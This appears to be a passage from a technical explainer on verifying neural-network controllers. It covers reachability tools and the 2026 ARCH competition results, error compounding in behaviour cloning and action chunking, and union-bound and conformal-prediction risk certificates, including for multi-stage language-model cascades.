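The theorem suggests where extra computation helps most. Cutting a box into pieces reduces r(0), and it can reduce c as well, because c is the worst rate over the region the box covers. Running the network verifier again on each piece reduces η, but this is usually the most expensive part of the analysis. The algorithm by Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore treats the two separately. At each control step, it does the following:

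1. Compute bounds on the network over the current box.
2. Follow the box for a fraction of the control interval, a tenth in their vehicle test, and extrapolate its width to the end.
3. If the width would exceed a chosen limit, go back to the start of the interval and halve the box along every axis.
4. Repeat this for each piece. Beyond a chosen number of cuts, reuse the network bounds from the larger box instead of computing new ones.

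The algorithm makes cuts during the run, in the regions where the boxes are growing, instead of cutting the whole starting set evenly in advance.

The paper reports a 33% improvement in accuracy in a quarter of the time, compared with the best existing methods. This figure comes from a system with two state variables, a network with 15 hidden neurons and a horizon of five steps. The final enclosure had an area of 0.0075, which is 25% smaller than the 0.010 from the closest competing method from another group, and it took 0.83 seconds to compute instead of 3.15.

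The gain was smaller for a vehicle with four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Compared with even splitting, one setting of the algorithm cut the computation time from 4.3 to 3.3 seconds and the volume of the final box by 2%. Another setting took 2.6 seconds but gave a box 23% larger. Both settings took longer than the 1.25 seconds of driving they analyzed, so they would be too slow to run on the vehicle.

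Halving a box along every axis gives 4 pieces with two state variables, 16 with four, and 4,096 with twelve. Splitting also doesn't work for every method. In tests by Schilling and colleagues, the older tool Sherlock diverged after seven steps on a double pendulum, even when they cut each dimension of the starting set into 30,000 pieces.

### What the tools can verify in 2026

The yearly ARCH competition gives the best available comparison. In the 2026 edition, four tools attempted twelve problems on the same 64-core server. CORA used polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach used linear bounds with Taylor models, and JuliaReach used zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, used intervals and polytopes together with CROWN's linear bounds.

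The table gives the proof times that Sasaki and colleagues report for the first three tools. The network sizes for the oscillating cart and the double pendulum come from Schilling and colleagues, who used these problems in 2021.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 of 20 neurons | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
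| Oscillating cart (ReLU controller) | 4 | 20 | 3 of 100 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 1 of 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 of 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | 20 | 2 of 25 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 of 256 | unknown | no result | unknown |

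The cruise-control problem is a weak test of tightness because it leaves 15 metres to spare. The unicycle problem is a better test because simulated runs enter the target region only at the last moment. In 2021, Schilling and colleagues first computed an enclosure that fitted inside the target in three of the four variables but slightly missed it in the fourth. They had to split the starting set into 24 boxes to complete the proof.

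Many of the long run times come from splitting the starting set into smaller boxes. On the oscillating cart, the JuliaReach entrants used 240 boxes and the CROWN-Reach entrants used 12. This fits the idea that JuliaReach does not preserve how the command depends on the state, although the tools differ in other ways. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the original volume.

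Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the craft's position. The speed limit probably doesn't explain all of the difficulty, because CORA's enclosure explodes before it is checked against that limit.

Other verdicts depend on how the entrants modelled the problem. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step. The entrants fixed a rule for the choice, such as always taking the middle value, so their proofs do not cover every choice the pilot could make. The immrax entrants assumed that the network updates its command continuously, and under this assumption they found a run in which the controller for a single pendulum fails. The other three tools proved the same controller safe with each command held for 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies. The immrax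 result for attitude control is unclear because the report's table lists it as falsified, while the report's text describes the problem as verified.

Progress on what the tools can prove has been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues found in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) that the returning tools had verified only one more case than in 2024. The verdicts again hardly changed in 2026, though JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. In 2025, when NNV still took part, its entrants had to cut the single pendulum's two-dimensional starting set into 1,400 regions, compared with 12 for JuliaReach, and NNV was too conservative to settle several of the larger problems.

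### Training a controller to be easier to verify

An engineer can also change the network instead of the verifier. One of the competition's problems tests this with a robot that has four state variables and must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 30 steps. The organisers provide two controllers, both with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to the results at individual states. For the other, they represented uncertainty about the state as a set and adjusted the weights according to the network's output over the entire set. The second method favours networks whose output varies little across a small region, which makes that output easier to enclose.

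| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s (640 pieces) | 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s (225 pieces) |

The change in training reduced CORA's time by a factor of about 180, far more than any tool gained between 2025 and 2026. JuliaReach produced a proof only after the change.

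Any loss in performance is harder to determine. Both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, but the report doesn't compare how directly they drive or how much effort they use. There is reason to expect some loss, since a controller that reacts less sharply to its inputs may also correct errors more slowly. The double pendulum results don't measure this loss, because the two controllers have to meet different requirements. The tools falsified the "more robust" controller and two of them verified the "less robust" one, but the more robust one has to stay within narrower limits. Measuring the loss would require testing both kinds of controller on the same task and scoring how well they perform it.

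### How far the proofs are from deployed systems

The networks in the competition have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues call them "fairly simple". No controller has more than 12 inputs. Most of the proofs cover between 10 and 50 steps, which is at most 20 seconds of operation. By comparison, a car that updates its commands ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour.

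In the competition's longest problem, a controller has to balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, with a new command every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps. No tool proved that the controller succeeds from all the original starting states. The CORA entrants proved it after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative, as one would expect if each step loosens the bounds a little.

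Certifying a loop over a long horizon may not always require a long computation. For example, researchers certified a cruise-control loop for unlimited time. The enclosure has to stop growing first, so this works best for loops in which both the true errors and the computed boxes contract.

The number of inputs is probably the harder limit. In 2021, Everett listed high-dimensional plants and realistic perception, such as camera input, among the open problems. The competition's controllers still receive a few numbers that describe the state directly. Even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image would give a controller 10,000 inputs, more than 800 times the competition's maximum. To verify a controller that uses such images, an engineer would also need a model of which images the camera can produce in each state.

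## Does a small training error guarantee a small error in the loop?

A small training error does not guarantee a small error in the loop. Training error measures how far the learned controller differs from the expert at states the expert visited, but the error recursion with the trusted loop's L requires a bound on that difference at states the learned controller visits. This mismatch in states increases the error by at most a factor that grows with the horizon when the actions are discrete choices, but the increase can be exponential in the horizon when they are continuous commands.

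*Imitation learning* means learning a controller from the demonstrations of an expert, which may be a person or a slower program. The simplest kind, *behaviour cloning*, treats the demonstrations as ordinary training data and fits a network that predicts the expert's action from the state. Every state in the data comes from a run that the expert controlled, so the data contains no examples of what follows from the network's own mistakes.

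### Discrete actions

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the standard analysis for discrete actions in 2010. In it, ε is the probability, averaged over the expert's states, that the learned controller picks a different action from the expert. A wrong action can take the controller to states it has never seen, where it may keep choosing wrongly until the end. Each of the T steps has about an ε chance of starting such a failure, which can include up to T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, the bound is 2.5 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.05 if the controller always saw the expert's states.

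The quadratic growth can actually occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. The program is trained with correct previous outputs but receives its own in use. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 0.001 leads to about 1.2 mistakes in 50 steps and 92 in 500.

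Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the learned controller goes:

1. Train a controller on the expert's runs.
2. Run that controller and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take at each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the controllers has an extra cost of at most about uTε. Here ε is the error on states that the learned controllers visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, then u is 2 and the bound for the same ε and T is 0.1. If some mistakes are beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. The value of ε may also be higher than in cloning, because one network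 now has to fit more kinds of states. The method also requires letting an imperfect controller run the machine, which may be unacceptable for a car.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests when it uses the logarithmic loss, which means choosing the controller that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. For a deterministic expert, the expected loss of reward is then at most about R·ln|Π|/n, which does not include the horizon. Here R is the range of the total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of candidate controllers, and n is the number of demonstrations.

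In the simplest case, suppose a candidate controller departs from the expert somewhere in 1% of runs. The chance that it agrees with the expert at every step of 1,000 demonstrations is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Longer runs give a controller more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also tests it on more steps.

The result requires that the candidates include the expert and that the same controller is used at every step. Training a separate controller for each step reintroduces a factor of T. A task that gives a reward at every step does too, because R then grows with the length of the run. Foster and colleagues also proved that, for deterministic experts, DAgger cannot improve on this result in general without further assumptions about the candidates.

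### Why continuous commands are different

Both analyses count an action as either right or wrong. A network that outputs a continuous acceleration almost never reproduces the expert's number exactly, so by this count it is wrong at nearly every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) quantifies this for a command that depends smoothly on one number. From n noise-free examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right command, but in the worst case it has zero chance of matching that command exactly.

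Rounding the commands to a fixed list makes exact agreement possible again but adds a rounding error at every step. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), these errors can accumulate without bound unless the plant itself is sufficiently stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues asked whether small errors stay small if the plant and the expert are both as well behaved as one could hope. The learner receives n runs of T steps from a deterministic expert. It does not know the plant's equations and cannot try anything out. Both the plant and the expert's controller are smooth, and both the plant alone and the plant with the expert are *exponentially stable*. This means that for any two runs with states x and x′ and commands u and u′,

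|xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁| ≤ Cρᵗ|x₁ − x′₁| + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ|uₖ − u′ₖ|,

where C is at least 1, ρ is below 1, and the sum runs over the steps up to t. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, a single command error of 0.01 shifts the next state by at most 0.02, and 49 steps later the shift is at most about 0.0001. Even if the error recurs at every step, the state never moves by more than 0.2.

Yet they constructed a family of such problems in which the error in the loop can be exponentially larger than the training error. Collecting more data can make a learner's error on the expert's states arbitrarily small. But for any algorithm that returns a *simple* controller, the error in the loop on some problem in the family is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable training error, up to a fixed ceiling. A controller is simple if it responds smoothly to the current state alone and any randomness it adds does not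 depend on the state. Ordinary cloned networks with smooth activations meet this definition.

The factor 1.05ᵀ is 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200, so halving the training error offsets the growth from only 14 more steps. The theorem covers every way of using the demonstrations, including methods that are given the cost to minimise, but it describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues tested a cloned controller on a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous commands, and found that the controller's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

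### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

The proof rests on a pair of plants, each with its own expert. For one choice of the parameter in the paper, they are as follows, where p and q are the state variables and u and w the commands:

| | Plant | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| System A | p′ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, q′ = −0.6p + 0.2q + w | u = −1.4p − 0.6q, w = 0.6p |
| System B | p′ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u, q′ = 0.2q + w | u = 0.9p − 0.6q, w = 0 |

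Both plants settle to zero without any commands. With its own expert, each follows p′ = 0 and q′ = 0.2q, so it settles faster. Suppose every demonstration starts with p = 0. Then p stays at zero, both experts give the commands u = −0.6q and w = 0, and the recorded runs are identical. The data contain nothing about how to respond when p is not zero.

A smooth controller that has learned these demonstrations must behave near zero like u = ap − 0.6q, for some number a that the data do not determine. The next value of p is then (1.4 + a)p in System A and (a − 0.9)p in System B. Errors in p shrink in System A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in System B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes errors grow by 15% a step in both systems, which is more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

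Either system would be safe with no commands at all, so the problem comes from copying the expert. Plant A stabilises itself because p and q act on each other. The expert's −0.6q term cancels part of that interaction, and its −1.4p term compensates. The learner copies the −0.6q term but not the −1.4p term, whose effect never appears in its training data.

The full construction must also push p away from zero, since a learner could copy a purely linear expert exactly. Half of the demonstrations therefore start in a separate region, where the expert's command is a complicated function of the state and takes the system to zero in one step. The learner only approximates this function, so its command leaves a small error in p, which then grows. A learner can avoid the growth by responding to q differently from the expert, but then it makes an error of a fixed size that more data will not reduce.

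*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) describes a similar case in a plasma model, where the expert never excites one of the wave patterns. A cloned controller with an arbitrarily small training error can add a slight bias to that pattern, which then grows exponentially.

### How this fits with contraction

The expert's loop contracts in both systems and removes any error in p within one step. But in System A with a = −0.25, the learned controller's disagreement with the expert changes the next value of p by 1.15p. This disagreement is zero on the demonstrations and grows as the state moves away from them.

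Cloning on these demonstrations therefore measures only ε₀, the learning error on the target path. It does not measure ε₁, the rate at which this error grows with distance from the path. Here ε₁ is 1.15, so the learned loop expands even though the expert's loop contracts perfectly.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the *learned* loop is exponentially stable, the extra cost of a run is at most C(2 + L_NN)/(1 − ρ) times the training error summed over the run, where L_NN is the controller's Lipschitz constant. This factor does not depend on the horizon. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and L_NN = 0.5, it is 50.

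### What happened when they trained on the hard case

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several controllers on a four-variable version of System A, using 8,192 demonstrations. They ran each controller for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states and measured how far it strayed in the direction where the expert stays at zero.

Ordinary cloning built up a large error in the loop, and this error rose as training went on, even though the error on held-out demonstrations fell. A *diffusion policy*, which produces a command by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages, built up less error. The error was smaller still, and no longer grew exponentially, when the policy produced four or eight commands at a time and carried them out without measuring the state in between.

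All the learned controllers did worse than random commands over the longer runs. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but the plant's own stability kept those errors from accumulating. Although random commands would be useless for any real task, the comparison shows that the learned controllers' feedback caused the errors to grow, since the plant was stable without it.

### Known equations, wider data and interaction

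The lower bound holds only when the learner does not know the plant. An engineer who has the plant's equations can reject every controller whose loop is unstable, although searching among the rest may take a lot of computation. The certificate that Li and colleagues computed for a pendulum is a check of this kind. The reachability tools of the last two sections also start from known equations, so the theorem does not affect them. The theorem matters most for robots that handle objects, where friction and contact are hard to model.

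Demonstrations that cover more states also help. If the expert's states at each step are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin path, a smooth controller with a small average error cannot have an error that rises steeply in any unseen direction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error in the loop then grows at most linearly with the horizon, even if the plant is unstable without control. In the example, a few demonstrations with p slightly off zero would reveal the missing term.

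Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, 2025) get this coverage by adding random noise to the commands while the expert is in control. The machine executes the noisy command, but the data record the command the expert intended, so the learner sees how the expert corrects the disturbance. The noise need not reach every state, because it pushes the machine in the same directions a command error could, and those are where the learner needs examples. Some runs should have no noise, because noise shifts the runs away from the expert's usual path, and a controller trained only on shifted runs keeps an error that more data may not remove.

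If a plant is unstable by itself, some change to the data is necessary. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with only the expert's ordinary runs, the error can grow as 2ᵀ for every algorithm and every kind of controller. DAgger also changes the data, by asking the expert what to do in states the learner reaches. But Zhang and colleagues found that on a simulated humanoid, poor early controllers could lead DAgger to collect unhelpful data, while plain noise worked reliably.

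### Other kinds of controller

When the plant is stable, changing the controller can be enough. This can also work for an unstable plant with a single variable. Suppose the plant follows either x′ = 1.2x + u or x′ = −1.2x + u, and the learner does not know which. Any smooth fixed response makes errors grow in one of the two cases. But a controller that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the commands is always right. The wrong command temporarily increases the size of the state by a factor of 2.4. Choosing between the two commands at random also works most of the time, which may help explain why diffusion policies did better in the experiment.

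In practice, robot builders use *action chunking*, in which the controller reads the state once, predicts the next k commands, and executes them without reading the state again. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the plant is exponentially stable and the chunks are long enough, the error in the loop is at most a constant times the training error, however long the run. They also assume that the controller would stabilise some model of the plant, though not necessarily an accurate one.

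Chunking works here because the plant shrinks errors between readings. Suppose the controller's response to each new reading can multiply an error by 4, while the plant removes 10% of the error at every step. With a reading at every step, errors can grow by a factor of 3.6 per step. With a reading every 14 steps, the factor between readings is 4 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.92, so errors shrink. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification. Predicting many commands but executing only the first does not give this benefit.

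For robot arms, a fast low-level controller usually provides the stable plant by driving the hand to a commanded position. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether such systems shrink errors by adding a small error to one command in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracking the deviation as the remaining commands played out. Over 24 steps, the deviation shrank by at least half at no more than 5.5% of the states in any data set and at least doubled at 3% to 31%. At the remaining states, the change was smaller or unclear. Most of the growth came in the first few steps, after which the deviation levelled off. Letting the controller choose a new command at every step seldom made the deviation shrink either. So the theorem's assumption often fails on the tasks people use chunking for, although the errors do not keep growing exponentially.

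### Why chunking works in practice

Chunking nevertheless raises success rates a great deal. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with single-step control and with a *delayed* controller, which chooses a new command at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. These are the success rates on some of their simulated tasks, with the best chunk length and delay:

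| Tasks | Single step | Chunks | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 69% | 89% | 94% |
| Libero-10 | 20% | 89% | 87% |
| Robomimic Can | 84% | 97% | 94% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% |

Delay alone gives much of the improvement. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an older observation contains less accumulated error, so it looks more like the training data. Without assuming that the plant contracts, they prove that errors can grow as 2ᵀ for single-step control, but at most in proportion to (k + 1)^(T/k) for both chunks and delays of length k. For T = 50 and k = 10, that lowers the factor from about 10¹⁵ to 161,051, but the bound is still far too loose for an error budget.

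Chunks may instead help because of how people demonstrate tasks. People pause, remember what they have just done, and use information the robot lacks, so their next action is hard to predict from the present image alone. A chunk can include the whole pause. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that this difficulty mattered more than compounding error in its tests. When the expert's actions depended only on the present state, controllers that took a new observation at every step generally did best. The same was true with human-like experts once the controller could see enough of the past.

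However, Zhang and colleagues had found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with full state information and an expert that used only the present state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a small training set, or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time, could explain this result. The dispute is unresolved, and both effects probably contribute.

Lack of data does not seem to be the main cause. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained controllers on a continuous stream of new simulated demonstrations. On two tasks, single-step controllers still failed almost completely, while controllers that output chunks of 25 commands worked.

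In other tests with fixed data sets, Park and Levine found that the controller's success rate generally stayed steady or improved while its error on held-out demonstrations got worse. The controller succeeded much less often when that error was lowest than it did at the end of training. An engineer who keeps the version with the lowest held-out error may therefore keep one that succeeds less often than a later version.

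## How do small failure probabilities add up over a run?

The probability that a run fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of its steps. This sum grows only in proportion to the number of steps and doesn't depend on a Lipschitz constant. However, it can be far larger than the real risk. The step probabilities also have to come from runs that resemble those the controller will make in use.

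### Adding and multiplying

Let pₖ be the probability that step k fails, for example because its error exceeds a stated limit. The run fails if at least one step does. Now count the failed steps in each run. The count is at least 1 in every run that fails and 0 in every other run, so its average cannot be smaller than the share of runs that fail. The average count is the sum of the step probabilities, which gives the *union bound*:

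P(run fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

The bound is exact when no run contains more than one failed step. A second failure in the same run increases the sum without increasing the probability that a run has at least one failure.

A slightly smaller bound comes from multiplying. The probability of getting through the whole run is the probability of passing step 1, times the probability of passing step 2 after passing step 1, and so on. Suppose each step fails with probability at most αₖ *given that no earlier step has failed*. Then

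P(run fails) ≤ 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)⋯(1 − α_T).

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves both bounds for chains of decisions and notes that ordinary calibration does not provide this conditional guarantee. For example, suppose two steps each fail in 5% of runs, but never in the same run. The total risk is 10%, while the product formula gives 9.75%. The condition does not hold because, among runs that pass step 1, step 2 fails in 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, which is more than 5%.

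When the risks are small, adding them gives nearly the same total as multiplying the steps' success probabilities and subtracting the product from 1. For fifty steps with a 0.1% risk each, addition gives a 5% risk of failure over the run and multiplication gives 4.9%. With a 2% risk per step, the results are 100% and 64%.

The conditional guarantee is also useful for cloned controllers, which may keep failing after a first mistake, because it places no requirement on the steps after that mistake.

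### When steps fail for the same reason

Suppose fog blinds a car's camera throughout one run in a thousand, and nothing else ever goes wrong. Each of the 50 steps then has a 0.1% chance of failing, and so does the whole run. Both bounds come to about 5%, fifty times the real risk.

When failures share causes, a run that any single failure would ruin is less likely to fail, but a system that relies on a backup is more likely to fail. Li gives an example with two components that each fail 5% of the time and whose failures have a correlation of 0.3. At least one fails in 8.3% of cases, compared with 9.75% if the failures were independent. Both fail in 1.7% of cases instead of 0.25%, so if one were the backup for the other, the pair would fail nearly seven times as often as it would with independent failures.

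### Split conformal prediction

Designers rarely know the failure probability of a step. *Split conformal prediction* uses test runs to find an error limit that a new run will respect with a chosen probability. It needs no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution. If δ is the permitted probability of exceeding the limit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the predictor or controller, and then leave it unchanged.
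2. Collect n new runs, the *calibration runs*, and give each a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the limit for the next run.

The method assumes that the calibration runs and the next run are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 19 calibration runs, it has one chance in twenty of being the largest, so it does not exceed the largest calibration score with a probability of at least 95%. With 99 runs, the limit for the same probability is the 95th smallest score. The position in step 4 cannot exceed n, so the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 runs.

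The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, and an unlucky set gives a limit that is too low. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the risk, meaning the probability that a new run exceeds the limit. By that formula, about one in seven sets of 19 runs gives a limit that new runs exceed more than 10% of the time. A designer who uses the largest score as the limit needs 90 calibration runs to be 99% confident that the risk is at most 5%.

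### Fifty limits or one

The steps within a run are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution, which is to calibrate each step separately on complete runs and combine the limits with the union bound. A total risk of 5% split evenly over 50 steps allows 0.1% per step, which requires at least 999 calibration runs. The same runs can be used for every step, because each run supplies one error per step.

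Alternatively, the designer can score each run by its largest error at any step. Only one limit then has to be calibrated, with the full 5% risk budget, and 19 runs are enough. To be 99% confident that the risk stays within budget, the designer needs 90 runs with the single score, compared with about 8,500 with fifty separate limits.

The single score can also give smaller limits from the same data. With 999 runs, separate calibration has to use the largest error from any run at each step. The single score uses the 950th smallest result, which leaves out the 49 worst runs. If a camera fault spoiled ten runs from beginning to end, all fifty separate limits would have to cover the resulting errors, but the single limit would not.

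A plain maximum has a drawback when errors grow during the run. If they are typically 0.1 metres at the first step and 1 metre at the last, the last step determines the score, and the first step gets a limit of about 1 metre too. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use a weighted maximum,

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_T R_T),

where Rₜ is the error at step t. If C is the calibrated limit on R, the limit at step t is C/wₜ. Giving the first step ten times the weight of the last would restore limits of about 0.1 and 1 metre.

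They choose the weights, which add up to one, to minimize C on runs not used for calibration. Using the calibration runs would tailor the score to them, so a new run would no longer be exchangeable with them. The search is a mixed-integer problem, which takes a lot of computation, but they prove that a simpler problem without integer variables has the same optimal value. In tests on predicting pedestrians' paths and a fighter jet's altitude, the resulting regions were much smaller than those from separate calibration.

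### Conformal limits in reachability

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of limit in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* to check controllers for machines whose equations are unknown. They train a network to predict the machine's next state and run it forward from a starting state. Calibration gives a limit on the distance between the predicted and real states at each step. The starting state passes if, at every step, every state within that distance of the predicted one is safe.

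Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration runs, reserving 100 of them for setting the weights, and allowed a risk of 10% per run. In most of their tests, the weighted maximum and the union bound certified nearly the same probability of safety, though the union bound did better on a drone moving in two dimensions. They attribute the similar results to their trained systems having similar errors at every step, which makes the best weights nearly equal. For the limits to agree, the largest errors must also have been close to the ordinary ones, or the errors at different steps must have been nearly unrelated.

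Their certificate combines the calibrated risk with the share of starting states that pass. Even if all 2,000 test states pass, it certifies only an 83% probability of safety, because the formula deducts the 10% risk budget and two allowances for the limited number of tests. The theorem also assumes that the limits hold with 90% probability from each starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. Adding the two risks would avoid that assumption and give about 87%, with 95% confidence in the test result.

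### Dividing the budget among the steps

Separate limits let the designer give some steps more of the risk budget than others, which a single score does not allow. Calafiore tested this on a simulated loop, using a linear model to predict the output four steps ahead. The total risk budget was 22%, and each calibration used 120 runs. A planner then chose the largest constant command that kept the predicted output, plus the calibrated margin, below a limit.

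| Steps with the most risk | Average command | Probability of exceeding the output limit |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| All equal | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| Earlier steps | 0.237 | 0.25% |

Prediction errors are largest at the later steps, so allowing more risk there reduces the margins that restrict the planner most. This permitted a command almost 50% larger with the same total risk budget.

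The probability of leaving the calibrated margins was about 6% for all three divisions, far below the 22% bound. The union bound accounts for little of this gap, since even if the errors at the four steps were independent, the bound would only fall to 20.3%. Most of the gap comes from requiring the certificate to hold with more than 90% confidence over the draw of the calibration runs. On average, the four step risks add up to only 8.3%, and this sum is still above 6% because it counts runs that leave the margins at more than one step more than once.

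### Stages that different teams have calibrated

A designer cannot always compute a single score for the run. The stages may come from different suppliers, who report only whether each stage failed. Li examines what the designer can still prove in that case.

For two stages, the risk is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q, where q is the probability that both fail. One might expect to handle three stages by subtracting the overlap of every pair, but this can give far too small a number. If three stages always fail together, with probability p, the formula gives 3p − 3p = 0. Li shows that pairwise data cannot determine the risk at all, using these two cases:

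| Number of stages that fail | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |

In both cases, each of the three stages fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. Yet the run fails 73% of the time in Case A and 96% in Case B. A valid upper bound adds the stages' failure probabilities, then subtracts only enough pairwise overlaps to connect the stages without forming a loop, which is two overlaps for three stages. Here it gives 1.5 − 2(0.27) = 0.96, the risk in Case B.

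Li then tested a two-stage security system on two collections of network traffic. A language model names the general type of traffic and then the specific variant of attack. Each stage returns a set of possible labels and fails if the true label is missing. The risk budget was 10%, divided equally, and these are averages over six models and both collections:

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Union bound | 10.0% |
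| Certificate from separate stage statistics | 9.9% |
| Joint audit | 8.6% |
| Observed failures | 7.3% |

A joint audit counts the test cases in which either stage failed and calculates an upper confidence limit from that count. Its bound was 13.7% tighter than the union bound. The modular certificate, which needs only each stage's failure rate and the overlap, was 0.6% tighter than the union bound. It combines three statistical estimates, each with its own safety margin, and these margins cancel most of the improvement.

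The joint audit improved on the union bound only when it was large enough. With about 400 test cases from one collection and 110 from the other, it gave a bound of 12.4%, which is worse than adding the stage risks. The 8.6% bound required 3,500 cases from the first collection and 1,376 from the second. If both stages fail together once in a thousand cases, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure.

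The joint audit improved on the union bound for all six models on one collection but for only one of the six on the other, where the two stages hardly ever failed together. Using a different model for the second stage left the average correlation almost unchanged, so the shared failures came from difficult traffic samples rather than a weakness of one model. An earlier version of the experiment had found a correlation of 0.78, but its second-stage labels were the first-stage labels renamed.

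Li's experiments cover only two stages. If designers can get the raw scores of all stages on the same cases, Li recommends calibrating the maximum of those scores, as in the whole-run method.

### A budget that the system does not use

A system whose failure rate is far below its certified limit may be using less risk than it is allowed, even if the bound is tight. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, studied a case in which the union bound is exact. Their cascade has three language models in order of price. Each model either answers a question or passes it on, and the system fails if the cascade accepts a wrong answer. The cascade accepts at most one answer per question, so the stage risks add up exactly to the total.

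Before using a cascade, Sun and colleagues measure each stage's risk on separate certification questions. With a total budget of 45%, they obtained these results:

| Test | Sum of stage risks in certification | Observed risk on 300 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22% | 24% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 36% | 35% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 41% | 17% |

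On GSM8K and HellaSwag, the sums are close to the observed risks, and the rest of the 45% budget is unused. Better mathematics could not reduce the unused part, but the designer could by choosing a smaller budget. The cascade passed certification on GSM8K with a budget of 30%.

On MMLU, the observed risk stayed at about 15% to 17% for every budget from 45% to 80%. The cheapest model alone gets only 25% of the test questions wrong, so a cascade of these models is unlikely to come near a risk of 80%. But this does not explain why the certification sum was 41%. With about 300 questions in each set, chance could hardly put it so far above the observed risk. The certification questions were probably harder than the test questions, which would mean that the two sets were not exchangeable. This mismatch made the certificate too cautious, but it would have been unsafe if the test questions had been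 the harder ones.

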